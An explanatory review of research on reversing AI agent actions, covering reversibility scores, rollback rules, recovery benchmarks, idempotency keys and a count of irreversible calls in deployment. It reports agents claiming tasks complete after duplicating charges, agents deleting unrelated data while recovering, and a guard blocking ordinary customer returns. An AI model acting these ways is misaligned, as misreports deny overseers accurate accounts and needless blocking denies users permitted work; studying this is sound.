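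Nobody paused these agents or asked a person for approval, so the replay can't show what users would have approved or what the agents would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi say they haven't established that the registry's labels are correct, that recovery is generally reliable, that using the scale reduces harm, or that different organisations would interpret the levels the same way. They propose having several people rate the tools independently, testing recovery while others are changing the same data, and running live trials that measure completed tasks, requests for approval and harm.

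## Two attempts to put a number on reversibility

On the R0 to R4 scale, an action that costs €5 to compensate can share a level with one that costs €50,000. Two papers try numbers instead of levels. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a score from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the score is too low. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calculates the share of an agent's tools whose effects can be freely undone, and how much extra work it takes to change course partway through a task.

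### A score for each action

POLAR is a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. When a call would change data, POLAR searches a table for a way to undo it. A human curator writes this table by hand for each set of tools and describes each tool using five relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example from airline bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w | None |
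| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Compensation | A further action recovers most of what was there, at a named loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights, where going back means paying a fare difference |
| Consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
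| External side effect | The tool sends something out or hands the case to a person | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1, and the loss is a fraction the curator sets in advance.

The search works backwards through the proposed calls, as a saga's compensating steps do. For each call, it lists the entries that could undo it, checks any conditions against the current database, and combines the entries into complete undo sequences. Each sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If no sequence reaches 0.80, POLAR blocks the call and the customer sees a standard refusal. POLAR never runs the undo steps or simulates the state the action would leave, so a high score shows only that the curator's table contains a way to undo the calls.

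Suppose an agent wants to move a passenger to another flight, and the curator is 90% confident that someone could rebook the old one. If rebooking loses 10% of the fare, the score is

0.9 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81,

and the call goes ahead. If it loses 15%, the score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and POLAR blocks the call. At this level of confidence the largest acceptable loss is about 11%. A curator who is certain of the entry can accept a loss of 20%.

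The formula can be read as the average share recovered, if w is the chance that the compensation works and a failed attempt recovers nothing. But it gives the same score, 0.81, to an undo with a known fee of 19% and to a free undo in which the curator has 81% confidence. The principal could remove the doubt about the free undo by trying it once on a test booking, but testing the other undo would not remove its fee.

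POLAR's scores are also less finely graded than the formula suggests. In 979 approved plans, Kang and colleagues found only four values: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810.

### What the formula omits

The loss is a fraction, so a 10% fee has the same effect on the score whether the booking cost €50 or €50,000. POLAR therefore doesn't solve the problem with R2. Someone would have to multiply the fraction by the amount at stake.

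Any external side effect scores zero, even if the third party is willing to help reverse it. If a curator had entered Citibank's payment as an external side effect, the money sent to lenders who returned it when asked would have scored zero, as would the money sent to those who went to court. An email to a client who has already agreed to message recall would score the same as an email to a stranger.

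The formula has no separate term for time, so it leaves out the undo window and the detection delay. A curator can define a loss as a delay in days, but must set its weight before the agent acts. A condition may hold when POLAR checks it but fail by the time anyone notices the mistake. For example, under Railway's 48-hour rule, a deleted volume would get the same score whether its owner looked for it after ten minutes or after three days.

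Scoring a sequence by its lowest-scoring step also ignores losses that add up. If an agent cancels ten €100 bookings and each cancellation scores 0.81 because of a 10% fee, the whole sequence also scores 0.81, although the principal loses €100 rather than the €10 lost on a single cancellation.

The appendix to *POLAR* does define a cumulative loss, the sum of (1 − score) × loss over the steps. But the program uses it only to choose among sequences that have already passed the 0.80 test, so no total can block a call. The program can also choose badly, because each step's loss enters the formula twice, which gives small losses too little weight. Suppose an agent proposes two purchases of equal price, and the curator is certain of every entry. One way of undoing them loses 10% on each purchase, and another loses nothing on the first and 15% on the second. The cumulative losses are 0.1 × 0.1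 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the program picks the way that loses more money.

### Gains in airline bookings, losses in retail

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). The agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks things up in a database, changes it where the company's policy allows, and earns a reward if the task ends correctly. For airline and retail tasks, the main check is whether the final database matches the one the correct actions would have produced (*When Should an Agent Refresh?*, 2026).

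Six models each attempted 50 tasks in each of three domains, three times per task, making 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and safety method. The table gives the average reward without POLAR and then with it. An average of 1 would mean that every run succeeded.

| Agent's model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
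| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

POLAR raised the average in 8 of the 18 combinations. It raised the airline scores of the four weaker models, lowered those of the two stronger ones, and lowered five of the six retail scores. These averages exclude runs that ended in a technical error, including more than half of Gemini's retail runs. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared only the attempts that finished both with and without POLAR. In that comparison, the 95% interval for the difference is entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in another four. It includes zero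 in the other ten, so the effect there is unclear.

The retail losses occurred because POLAR's table treats returning or exchanging delivered goods as an external side effect. POLAR therefore blocked GPT-OSS-120B's attempts to process a return 150 times, although returns are an ordinary customer request. In the machine example, acting early was worthwhile if its value exceeded the chance of a mistake times the reversal loss. POLAR estimates something like the reversal loss, but not the value of acting or the chance of a mistake. When a customer has just asked for a return, the value of acting is high and the chance of a mistake is probably small.

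### Would refusing everything have done as well?

On some tasks an agent earns the reward by changing nothing. If a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the policy, the correct final database is the original one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In retail, doing nothing passes only 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4%, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). A guard that refused every change could therefore raise a weak airline agent's score, but it would make a retail agent fail almost every task.

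POLAR's results look much like that. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the six airline results, which rearranges to

reward with POLAR = 0.37 + 0.24 × reward without it.

An agent that always failed on its own would thus score about 0.37 with POLAR, close to the score Zhu and colleagues reported for empty responses. On the retail line, such an agent would score 0.06, also close to the score for doing nothing. Six models are too few to prove much, and the scores for doing nothing come from the older benchmark. But the small slope, 0.24, suggests that POLAR removed most of the difference between good and bad airline agents.

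A more direct test points to the same conclusion. The researchers reran Qwen3-8B on airline tasks with parts of the table switched off. POLAR raised the reward by 0.080 with the full table (95% interval 0.013 to 0.147) and by 0.087 with only exact inverses allowed (0.020 to 0.153). The airline table has no exact inverses, because a passenger who cancels and rebooks gets a new reservation number, so the second version blocked nearly every change. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and each version had its own baseline. The test showed no benefit from grading, but it can't rule out a modest one.

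The choice of threshold could matter for airline agents. In a separate set of logged decisions where POLAR had found at least one possible undo, 37% of the airline decisions reached 0.80 and all reached 0.50. All the retail decisions in that set reached 0.80, so the threshold made no difference there. Nobody has tested how a lower threshold would affect the airline rewards.

Even a clear gain in reward wouldn't have shown that POLAR prevented harm. Reward rises when an agent completes more tasks, and an agent can fail a task without damaging anything. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, and nobody labelled which were mistakes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they say that whether POLAR is better than "a trivial conservative blocker" is still untested.

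In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) counted wrongful changes directly on the same benchmark. Two models running without a guard changed the database when they should have left it alone in 58 of 300 airline runs (19.3%), but in only 2 of 240 retail runs (0.8%). A guard on the retail agent therefore had almost no such changes to prevent. It could still have stopped the agent from making a permitted change to the wrong item, an error Im did not count.

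A fair test also has to count the correct actions that a guard blocks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) does this for a guard that checks each change against the airline's rules rather than a list of undo steps. Without the guard, the agent made at least one wrong change in 54 of 100 runs. With it, no change that went through broke the rules, which is about what one would expect of a guard that enforces them. More informatively, the guard would have blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the answer key. Running POLAR on the same 49 changes would take little effort and would show how many of them it blocks.

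### Counting the tools that anyone can undo

Zhai and colleagues consider an agent that has done nothing wrong. It is halfway through a task when the user changes the instructions, and some of its work no longer fits. They divide actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent*: the action reads something but changes nothing outside the agent, as a web search does. (The MCP hint of the same name means something else.)
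- *Reversible*: an exact inverse exists, such as deleting a file that the agent created.
- *Compensable*: no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves a state that is acceptable under the new instructions, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible*: no compensation exists, or it costs too much, as with a settled payment.

The *reversibility ratio* of a task is the share of its tools that belong to the first two classes. In one of their test scenarios an agent plans an event. The description names two search tools, three for drafting a plan, a budget and a guest list, five for sending messages and making bookings, and two for payments. The searches are idempotent, the drafts reversible, the messages and bookings compensable, and the payments irreversible. The ratio is therefore

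(2 + 3) ÷ 12 = 0.42.

A principal can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it doesn't measure how reversible each tool's actions are. It averages a yes-or-no test over a list of tools, so a booking with a €5 cancellation fee counts the same as a payment that nobody can recover.

### The cost of changing course

Zhai and colleagues' other number, *adaptation cost*, measures what a change of instructions costs:

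adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work.

Suppose the agent spends eight steps on searches and drafts, then sends a proposal for an indoor dinner as its ninth. The user now wants an outdoor barbecue. If each step costs €2 and a correction email costs €5, starting again costs €5 + 9 × €2 = €23, while going back to just before the proposal costs €5 + €2 = €7.

This is close to what an earlier section called reversal cost, and unlike POLAR's score it grows with the number of steps and the size of the fees. It has no term for interim harm, residue, or time spent waiting on a third party. Neither of its terms would include the loss to a guest who turned down another invitation because of the first proposal. Zhai and colleagues leave the unit of cost open and count steps in their experiments, so they don't have to decide how much to count for the awkwardness of an email.

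To keep this cost low, they use the *earliest-conflict rollback* rule. The software goes through the agent's past actions in order and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible one still fits the new instructions. It stops at the earliest action that doesn't fit, undoes or compensates everything from that point on, and has the agent plan the rest again. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new instructions, no plan can fully satisfy them.

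Zhai and colleagues prove that no other rollback point has a lower cost, under three assumptions: only compensable and irreversible actions can make earlier work incompatible with the new instructions, going back further never lowers the cost of compensation, and going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work. Rolling back only to a later point would leave the conflict in place, and rolling back to an earlier one can't lower the cost.

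These assumptions can fail in ordinary tasks. If an indoor dinner becomes a barbecue, its budget may be wrong, but the rule doesn't check the budget because it is only a draft. The agent has to notice any error when it plans again. A shop may also charge a fee to remove one item but cancel the whole order for free, which makes going back further cheaper.

A larger limitation is that the proof compares only points to rewind to, so "optimal" means the best of those points. Suppose the agent orders indoor catering and then books a photographer, and only the catering conflicts with the new plan. The rule rewinds to before the catering order, which cancels both. If the cancellation fees are €50 for the catering and €100 for the photographer, this costs €150, and the agent then has to book the photographer again. Cancelling only the catering would cost €50.

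### A 14.6-fold reduction in wasted steps

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in three simulated scenarios: planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. In the main experiment, they divided 1,008 runs equally among seven methods, all using DeepSeek-V3, an older model. A separate language model gave each result a quality score from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Wasted steps per run |
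|---|---|---|
| Agent had them from the start (the ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Start again from nothing | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Return to a checkpoint saved every five steps | 2.96 | 3.35 |
| Roll back to the first compensable action, whether or not it conflicts | 2.90 | 0.74 |
| Add the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |

Starting again wasted 14.6 times as many steps as rollback, for similar quality. The 95% interval for the difference in quality runs from 0.27 lower to 0.05 higher with rollback, so rollback may be slightly worse. Rollback also used about 137,000 tokens per run, compared with 117,000 for starting again. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, so rollback could cost more despite wasting fewer steps.

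The size of the saving depends heavily on the experiment's design. The new instructions always contradicted the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it. In each scenario, that action followed eight steps of searching and drafting. The rule therefore had only about one step to discard, and no later booking, like the photographer's, could be cancelled needlessly. In a further test, the researchers varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model. Starting again wasted about eleven times as many steps as rollback when the instructions came at the same point, five times as many when they came late, and under four times as many when they came after every costly action.

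The count of wasted steps is a little unclear. In the one run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, restarting discarded nine earlier steps, but its waste count is 17.

The benefit of rollback also depended on how well the agent could replan. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07 for quality, no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the new instructions.

### Tools are not calls

From the reversibility ratio, Zhai and colleagues derive a prediction about how much trouble a task will cause. They state that an agent's record of n steps contains, on average, at least

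(1 − ratio) × n

actions with an unavoidable cost. If this were true, a principal could estimate an agent's exposure from its list of tools alone.

The researchers' own scenarios contradict it. The run described closely was an event-planning task with a ratio of 0.25. The formula predicts at least 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 costly actions in its first nine steps, but there was one. The full scenario does no better. Its 15 steps include five compensable actions and two irreversible ones, seven in all, while the ratio of 0.42 from the twelve named tools predicts at least 8.75. (The description may not name every tool. Switching off costly tools from those twelve could only raise the ratio above 0.42, so it is unclear how the experiment reached 0.25.)

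The formula fails because the ratio counts tools and the prediction is about calls. What a principal needs is

expected costly calls = n × share of calls that go to costly tools.

This matches the original formula only if costly tools make up the same share of calls as they do of the tool list. They seldom do, because agents tend to look up several things before they change one. According to Barres and colleagues, the airline agent in τ²-bench has six tools that read and six that write. If we treat every write as costly, the ratio is 0.5 and the formula predicts at least five costly calls out of ten, but an agent that makes nine lookups and then one cancellation has made only one costly call.

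The formula can also give a minimum far below the actual number of hard-to-reverse actions. If one tool in ten sends email and a faulty agent sends 40 messages in 50 calls, the formula gives a minimum of five, which is correct but not useful. The ratio is also easy to inflate. Adding twelve search tools that the event planner never uses would raise its ratio from 0.42 to 0.71.

Even the corrected formula only counts the calls that might be expensive to undo. Zhai and colleagues reason that an action costs something only if it conflicts with what the user now wants. A change of menu, for example, needn't affect the venue booking. To turn the count into an expected cost, a principal would need records of which tools the agent calls, how often calls to each tool turn out to be wrong or unwanted, and how much they cost to correct.

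## Whether agents can carry out a recovery: the UndoBench experiments

POLAR's table shows that a way to undo an action exists, but POLAR never runs it, and an agent can get the recovery wrong. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through simulated business tasks and then checked what had happened in the systems the agents were using.

An agent that fails after an interruption may have been unable to do the task anyway. Sah and colleagues therefore ran each task twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with a fault. Their main measure counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

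conditional recovery rate = pairs where both runs succeeded ÷ pairs where the normal run succeeded.

The main study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 workflows held back during the benchmark's development. A run counted as a recovery only if it finished the task with every required action done exactly once. The normal run succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs (83.54%). In 1,124 of those, the agent also recovered from the fault, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72%.

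### A charge that goes through twice

Every fault in the main study was a *lost acknowledgement*. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to renew a €1,200 subscription. The service charges the customer's card, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent, so the agent receives only a timeout error. It could have received the same error if the request had never arrived. If the agent sends the request again, the service charges the customer a second time, for a total of €2,400.

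Naive retry, the simplest recovery method in the study, repeats a failed call up to three times. It produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of its 960 trials. Each duplicate is a new mistake that someone has to reverse, in this case with a refund.

An *idempotency key* prevents the second charge. It is a string that the agent's software attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without acting again. The agent can then retry safely without knowing whether the first attempt worked.

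Sah and colleagues' second method attached a key to every request that changed data, but only three of the 12 workflows had servers that tracked keys. The table groups the workflows by how the server handles a repeated request, and counts recoveries among pairs whose normal run succeeded.

| What the server does with a repeat | Workflows | Naive retry | Retry with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the key | Subscription renewal, wire transfer, sending notifications | 158 of 234 | 234 of 234 |
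| Rejects the repeat, or ends in the same state | Switching to a new software version, tagging a release, changing a database's structure | 185 of 208 | 195 of 208 |
| Carries it out again | Six others, such as paging an engineer or copying files | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| All | 12 | 343 of 802 | 429 of 802 |

Keys gave full recovery wherever the server recognised them and no recovery where the server carried out every repeat. The small gain in the middle row is probably not due to keys, since those servers don't track them. The overall rate of 46.72% therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choice of workflows, half of which had no protection against repeats. The overall advantage of keys was 10.7 percentage points, but this is uncertain because there were so few workflows (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 24).

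As with message recall and Railway's 48-hour window, the third party cooperates in advance, in this case by building a server that recognises keys.

### Reversible tasks and repeated requests

Sah and colleagues also classified each workflow by whether people could reverse its effects.

| Class | Workflows | Naive retry | Retry with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 1 | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
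| Compensatable | 9 | 189 of 568 (33%) | 275 of 568 (48%) |
| Irreversible | 2 | 74 of 154 (48%) | 74 of 154 (48%) |

With naive retry, agents recovered more often in the irreversible workflows than in the compensatable ones. But the 48% recovery rate in the irreversible workflows averages two opposite results. Agents paged the engineer twice in every trial, and sent the notifications correctly in every counted trial. The one reversible workflow did well because Git blocks a second release tag with the same name, whether or not the first can be deleted.

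The UndoBench experiment measured whether the agent finished the task without repeating anything. Despite its name, it didn't test whether agents can undo a completed action, although the classes describe how hard an effect is to undo. Sah and colleagues left sagas and restoring from a saved state out of the comparison, and they didn't test faults during a compensating step.

### Newer models and other kinds of interruption

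Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B are old as well as small, so the researchers repeated the study with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Model | Normal success | Recovery, naive retry | Recovery with keys | Trials with duplicates, naive retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.69% | 21.08% | 33.33% | 65.62% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.71% | 21.89% | 33.07% | 51.25% |

These recovery rates are lower than those of the small models, but they are too uncertain to show that newer models are worse at recovering. The 95% interval for Gemini with naive retry runs from 3% to 44%.

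Changing the servers made a much larger difference than changing the models. When Sah and colleagues gave all 12 workflows servers that recognised keys, the two newer models recovered in 741 of 762 pairs (97.24%), with no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model's service returned an error or an invalid response before the agent called any tool.

Whether naive retry worked also depended on when the fault occurred. When the connection failed before the server had done anything, naive retry recovered in 78% of pairs with the newer models, compared with 21% after a lost acknowledgement.

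Interruptions halfway through a change were the hardest to recover from. In the four workflows where the researchers could simulate them, naive retry and retry with keys never recovered. Checking the state of the system before retrying worked in one workflow, because the new version of the software was already in place and the agent only had to direct traffic to it. In the Git workflow, the interruption left a lock file that blocked further work, and the recovery software had no step for removing it, so checking first did not help.

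### When checking finds nothing

Naive retry is a rule in the software around the model, so UndoBench's duplicates don't necessarily reflect the model's own judgement. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let models decide what to do after a fault in 25,930 simulated episodes. The six strongest models duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked whether the action had gone through before trying again.

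Both studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Li's, it duplicated actions in 14% of episodes where a check could have revealed what happened, compared with 66% in UndoBench. The tasks differ, and Li told the model to make sure every action happened exactly once, but UndoBench's automatic retries probably explain much of the gap. When Li added similar retries, Gemini's duplicate rate across all faults rose from 26% to 49%.

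Checking works only if the effect is already visible. In a *late commit*, the request times out but takes effect after the agent has checked. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. They did so in 74% of episodes where the network delivered a single request twice, which produces no error for an agent to notice.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the late-commit problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose the first request is lost in one case and takes effect an hour later in another. Every check during that hour gives the same answer in both cases, so an agent that sends a second request within the hour to finish the task in the first case will also send one in the second, where the action then happens twice.

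Waiting longer helps, but it is slow. Li tested delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Every action done exactly once | Average simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Letting every service accept keys reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across the faults Li tested, though the software didn't force agents to use the keys.

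A misleading check can be worse than no check. When a service offered no way to check whether an action had gone through, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated the action in 13% of episodes. When they could check, they duplicated it in about 30% of episodes, because they trusted a result that couldn't show a request still on its way.

Agents also rarely reported the duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A principal who relies on such reports might not learn of a double charge until the customer reads a bank statement. That could take weeks, even though the agent had immediate evidence that the request had gone wrong.

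### A new key for the same request

A retry is protected only if it carries the original key and the server still has a record of that key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models would choose the right key after a timeout when the prompt also displayed an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna made a properly protected retry in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the right key every time.

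The software around the model can create the key instead. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. Including the block of time lets an identical order placed next week count as new. But unless the software saves the first key, a retry that falls into the next block will get a new key, and the server will treat it as a separate request.

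Keys also can't stop an agent from doing something new and wrong while recovering. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied naturally occurring failures in agent-written code. They estimated that when the code had changed something before failing, the agent's next steps caused lasting harm in 24.6% of cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). The cases came mostly from a simulated shopping app, and many of the models were old.

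Of the 30 harmful recoveries Trofimov and Novikov found, 20 repeated an action, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. Some agents emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that keys based on the content of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. The same keys would also have matched legitimate actions in 30 episodes, such as when an agent had cleared the cart and needed to add the same product again.

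### Help from people, and the time it takes

In UndoBench's main study, a run with a fault took 3.8 seconds on average, less than a second longer than a normal run. PocketOS waited two days for a restoration that took half an hour, because it first had to reach someone who could help. UndoBench includes no support desk or bank, so a principal can't use its results to predict how long a recovery will take or whether an outsider will agree to it.

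Li's benchmark includes a very helpful human operator, who knows which requests went through and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes, except in one test where the operator never answers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, let agents check, wait, retry, compensate or hand the problem to a person, but didn't simulate the person's response. Two small models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks when a planning program recommended each next step, and 9 of 58 when they had the same evidence but no recommendation. Agents may therefore need help choosing a recovery step even when they have the relevant facts. The advice may not have to be sophisticated, because in a separate test without language models, fixed rules completed as many tasks as the planner.

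An agent's software can also prevent duplicate actions without being able to establish what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. The software had idempotency keys but no step for comparing its records with the outside system. It avoided duplicates in all 100 trials but couldn't establish the outcome in any of them.

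*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) illustrates another problem with that uncertainty, using the example of a purchase that times out while several agents share a spending limit. If the software releases the money reserved for the purchase, the agents may overspend, but if it holds the money indefinitely, it may block useful work.

### What outside services would have to offer

Most online services expect people to make occasional, deliberate requests. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that services should now expect many requests that agents will later cancel, retry or reverse. They propose five features:

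- *Transaction identifiers.* A service accepts an identifier for the agent's whole task, passes it on to any other service it uses, and can reverse everything done under it.
- *Tentative changes.* A change takes effect only when the agent confirms it, or else comes with a compensating action.
- *Conditional changes.* A change goes through only if the data is still as the agent last saw it, like the command in the SQLite tests that reset a price only where it was still €12.
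- *Declared inverses.* Each operation states whether it only reads, can safely run twice or can be reversed, and names the operation that reverses it.
- *Cheap copies.* Each agent works on its own version of the data, and a later merge reveals any conflicts before one agent's work erases another's.

Mraz and colleagues haven't tested these features, and some would shift costs onto other people. Suppose a hotel holds a room until an agent confirms the booking. The agent can cancel freely, but the hotel can't sell the room to anyone else in the meantime. A short hold may expire before the agent finishes a long task, but the hotel may lose a guest if the hold is long. One question Mraz and colleagues leave open is how long services should keep tentative changes.

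Other actions can be undone only if whoever builds the tool prepares for it. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each tool into three parts. The first saves what an undo will need, the second performs the action, and the third reverses it on request. A tool that deletes a database would first copy its contents. The researchers found no way to write the third part for sending external email or making a payment, so their software holds these actions back until other agents' work can no longer conflict with them.

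Idempotency keys require much less of a service, but they are far from universal. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry practice, only two of the 11 kinds of request that could cause a duplicate accepted a key. Internet engineers are still working on a standard way to send one, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) published their latest draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, in October. Before connecting an agent, a principal can check the supplier's documentation for whether the service accepts keys and how long it stores them.

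## How often deployed agents do something irreversible

The recovery experiments mostly used simulated tasks, so they can't measure how often deployed agents take irreversible actions. The only large count so far seems to be Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers had Claude classify each call in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

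That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. At the average rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day, or about 1,000 in a working year.

Most of these actions were presumably what the principal wanted. The study's one example is sending an email to a customer, which counts as irreversible whether the email is correct or goes to the wrong customer. If one irreversible action in 100 is a mistake, the agent with 500 calls a day makes an irreversible mistake every 25 working days. At one in 1,000, it makes one a year. The study didn't count mistakes, so a principal would have to estimate the error rate from its own records.

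### Claude as the judge

With almost a million calls, the sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Wrong labels could matter far more, because irreversible calls are so rare. Suppose Claude recognises 80% of irreversible calls but also labels 0.5% of the others irreversible. It would then report a rate of 0.8% when the true rate was just under 0.4%, and most of the calls it labelled irreversible would be reversible. If it missed half of the irreversible calls but never mislabelled a reversible one, a reported rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1.6%.

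The study's main text doesn't give an error rate for this label, and the exact definition is in an appendix. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting customers' calls.

Such classifications can go wrong. Anthropic's later *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the company's tool for analysing conversations is sensitive to the wording of a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. If the question requires Claude to state each user's attitude towards running, Claude may decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it. The February study reduced this risk by letting Claude answer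 "not inferable".

Even a careful judge sees only what is in the record of the call and the conversation before it. For example, someone reading the record up to PocketOS's deletion might have thought the command would affect only a test environment, and so labelled it reversible.

Some of the calls may have had no real-world effect. For example, Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through, and believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. If Claude labelled simulated actions irreversible, the 0.8% figure is too high.

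### Half of the calls are software work

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The study doesn't give an irreversible rate for each field, but the totals limit what those rates could be. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the average for everything else would be about 1.6%, so an agent making 500 calls a day outside software would take eight irreversible actions rather than the four expected from the overall average. A single field's rate could be much higher. If a field made up 3% of the calls and contained all of the irreversible ones, more than a quarter of its calls would be irreversible.

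The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits the same file 50 times in an afternoon adds 50 calls to the total, while a customer service agent that settles a complaint with two lookups and an email adds three. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, goes further than the data, since half of all calls could come from far fewer than half of all agents.

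An agent's calls also change over the course of a task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) sorted the calls in benchmark runs into those that read or search and those that write or run commands. In several sets of runs on coding and data analysis, reading and searching made up 60% to 80% of calls in the first quarter of the run and almost none in the last. The shift was weaker in a benchmark where agents worked mostly by running commands, because even commands that only list files were counted with the writes. If irreversible actions follow the same pattern as writes and commands, they cluster near the end, and a principal who watches only the start of a long task will see few of them.

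### Counting tools, calls and conversations

In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21.5% of tools are at R4, the irreversible level. Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of calls, not tools, so the two figures don't conflict. For example, if two of an agent's ten tools do irreversible things and two of its 250 calls go to those tools, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are.

Agents look things up more often than they change them, but this probably explains only part of the gap. If the registry's mix of tools were typical and every call to an R4 tool were irreversible, the average tool at the other levels would have to receive 34 times as many calls as the average R4 tool. That is possible, but much of the gap may arise because the registry rates each tool by its most serious effect, even if agents mostly use it for something harmless. If only one in ten calls to R4 tools did something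 irreversible, the other tools would need to average only about three times as many calls.

The two counts also cover different tools and use different definitions. The registry draws on 20 servers, while Anthropic's customers can connect Claude to any tools they choose. Waghmare and Sufi describe their figures as counts of draft judgments, not rates of irreversible behaviour in use.

They did count calls when they replayed recorded benchmark runs. In the runs without an attack, their software would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 21.7%. The similarity to 21.5% is a coincidence. The software requests approval for actions at R2 and R3 as well as R4, so the 21.7% includes actions that someone could compensate for or recover from with effort, and many of the benchmark tasks are designed to test whether an agent changes the right thing.

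The nearest comparable study of real use counts conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, from April and May 2026. A model sorted each task into one of four tiers based on whether its results were fully reversible, partially reversible or irreversible, who would see them, and how large their impact could be. Excluding the 34% of conversations with no actionable task, 44% were "consequential" and 12% "high-stakes". In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

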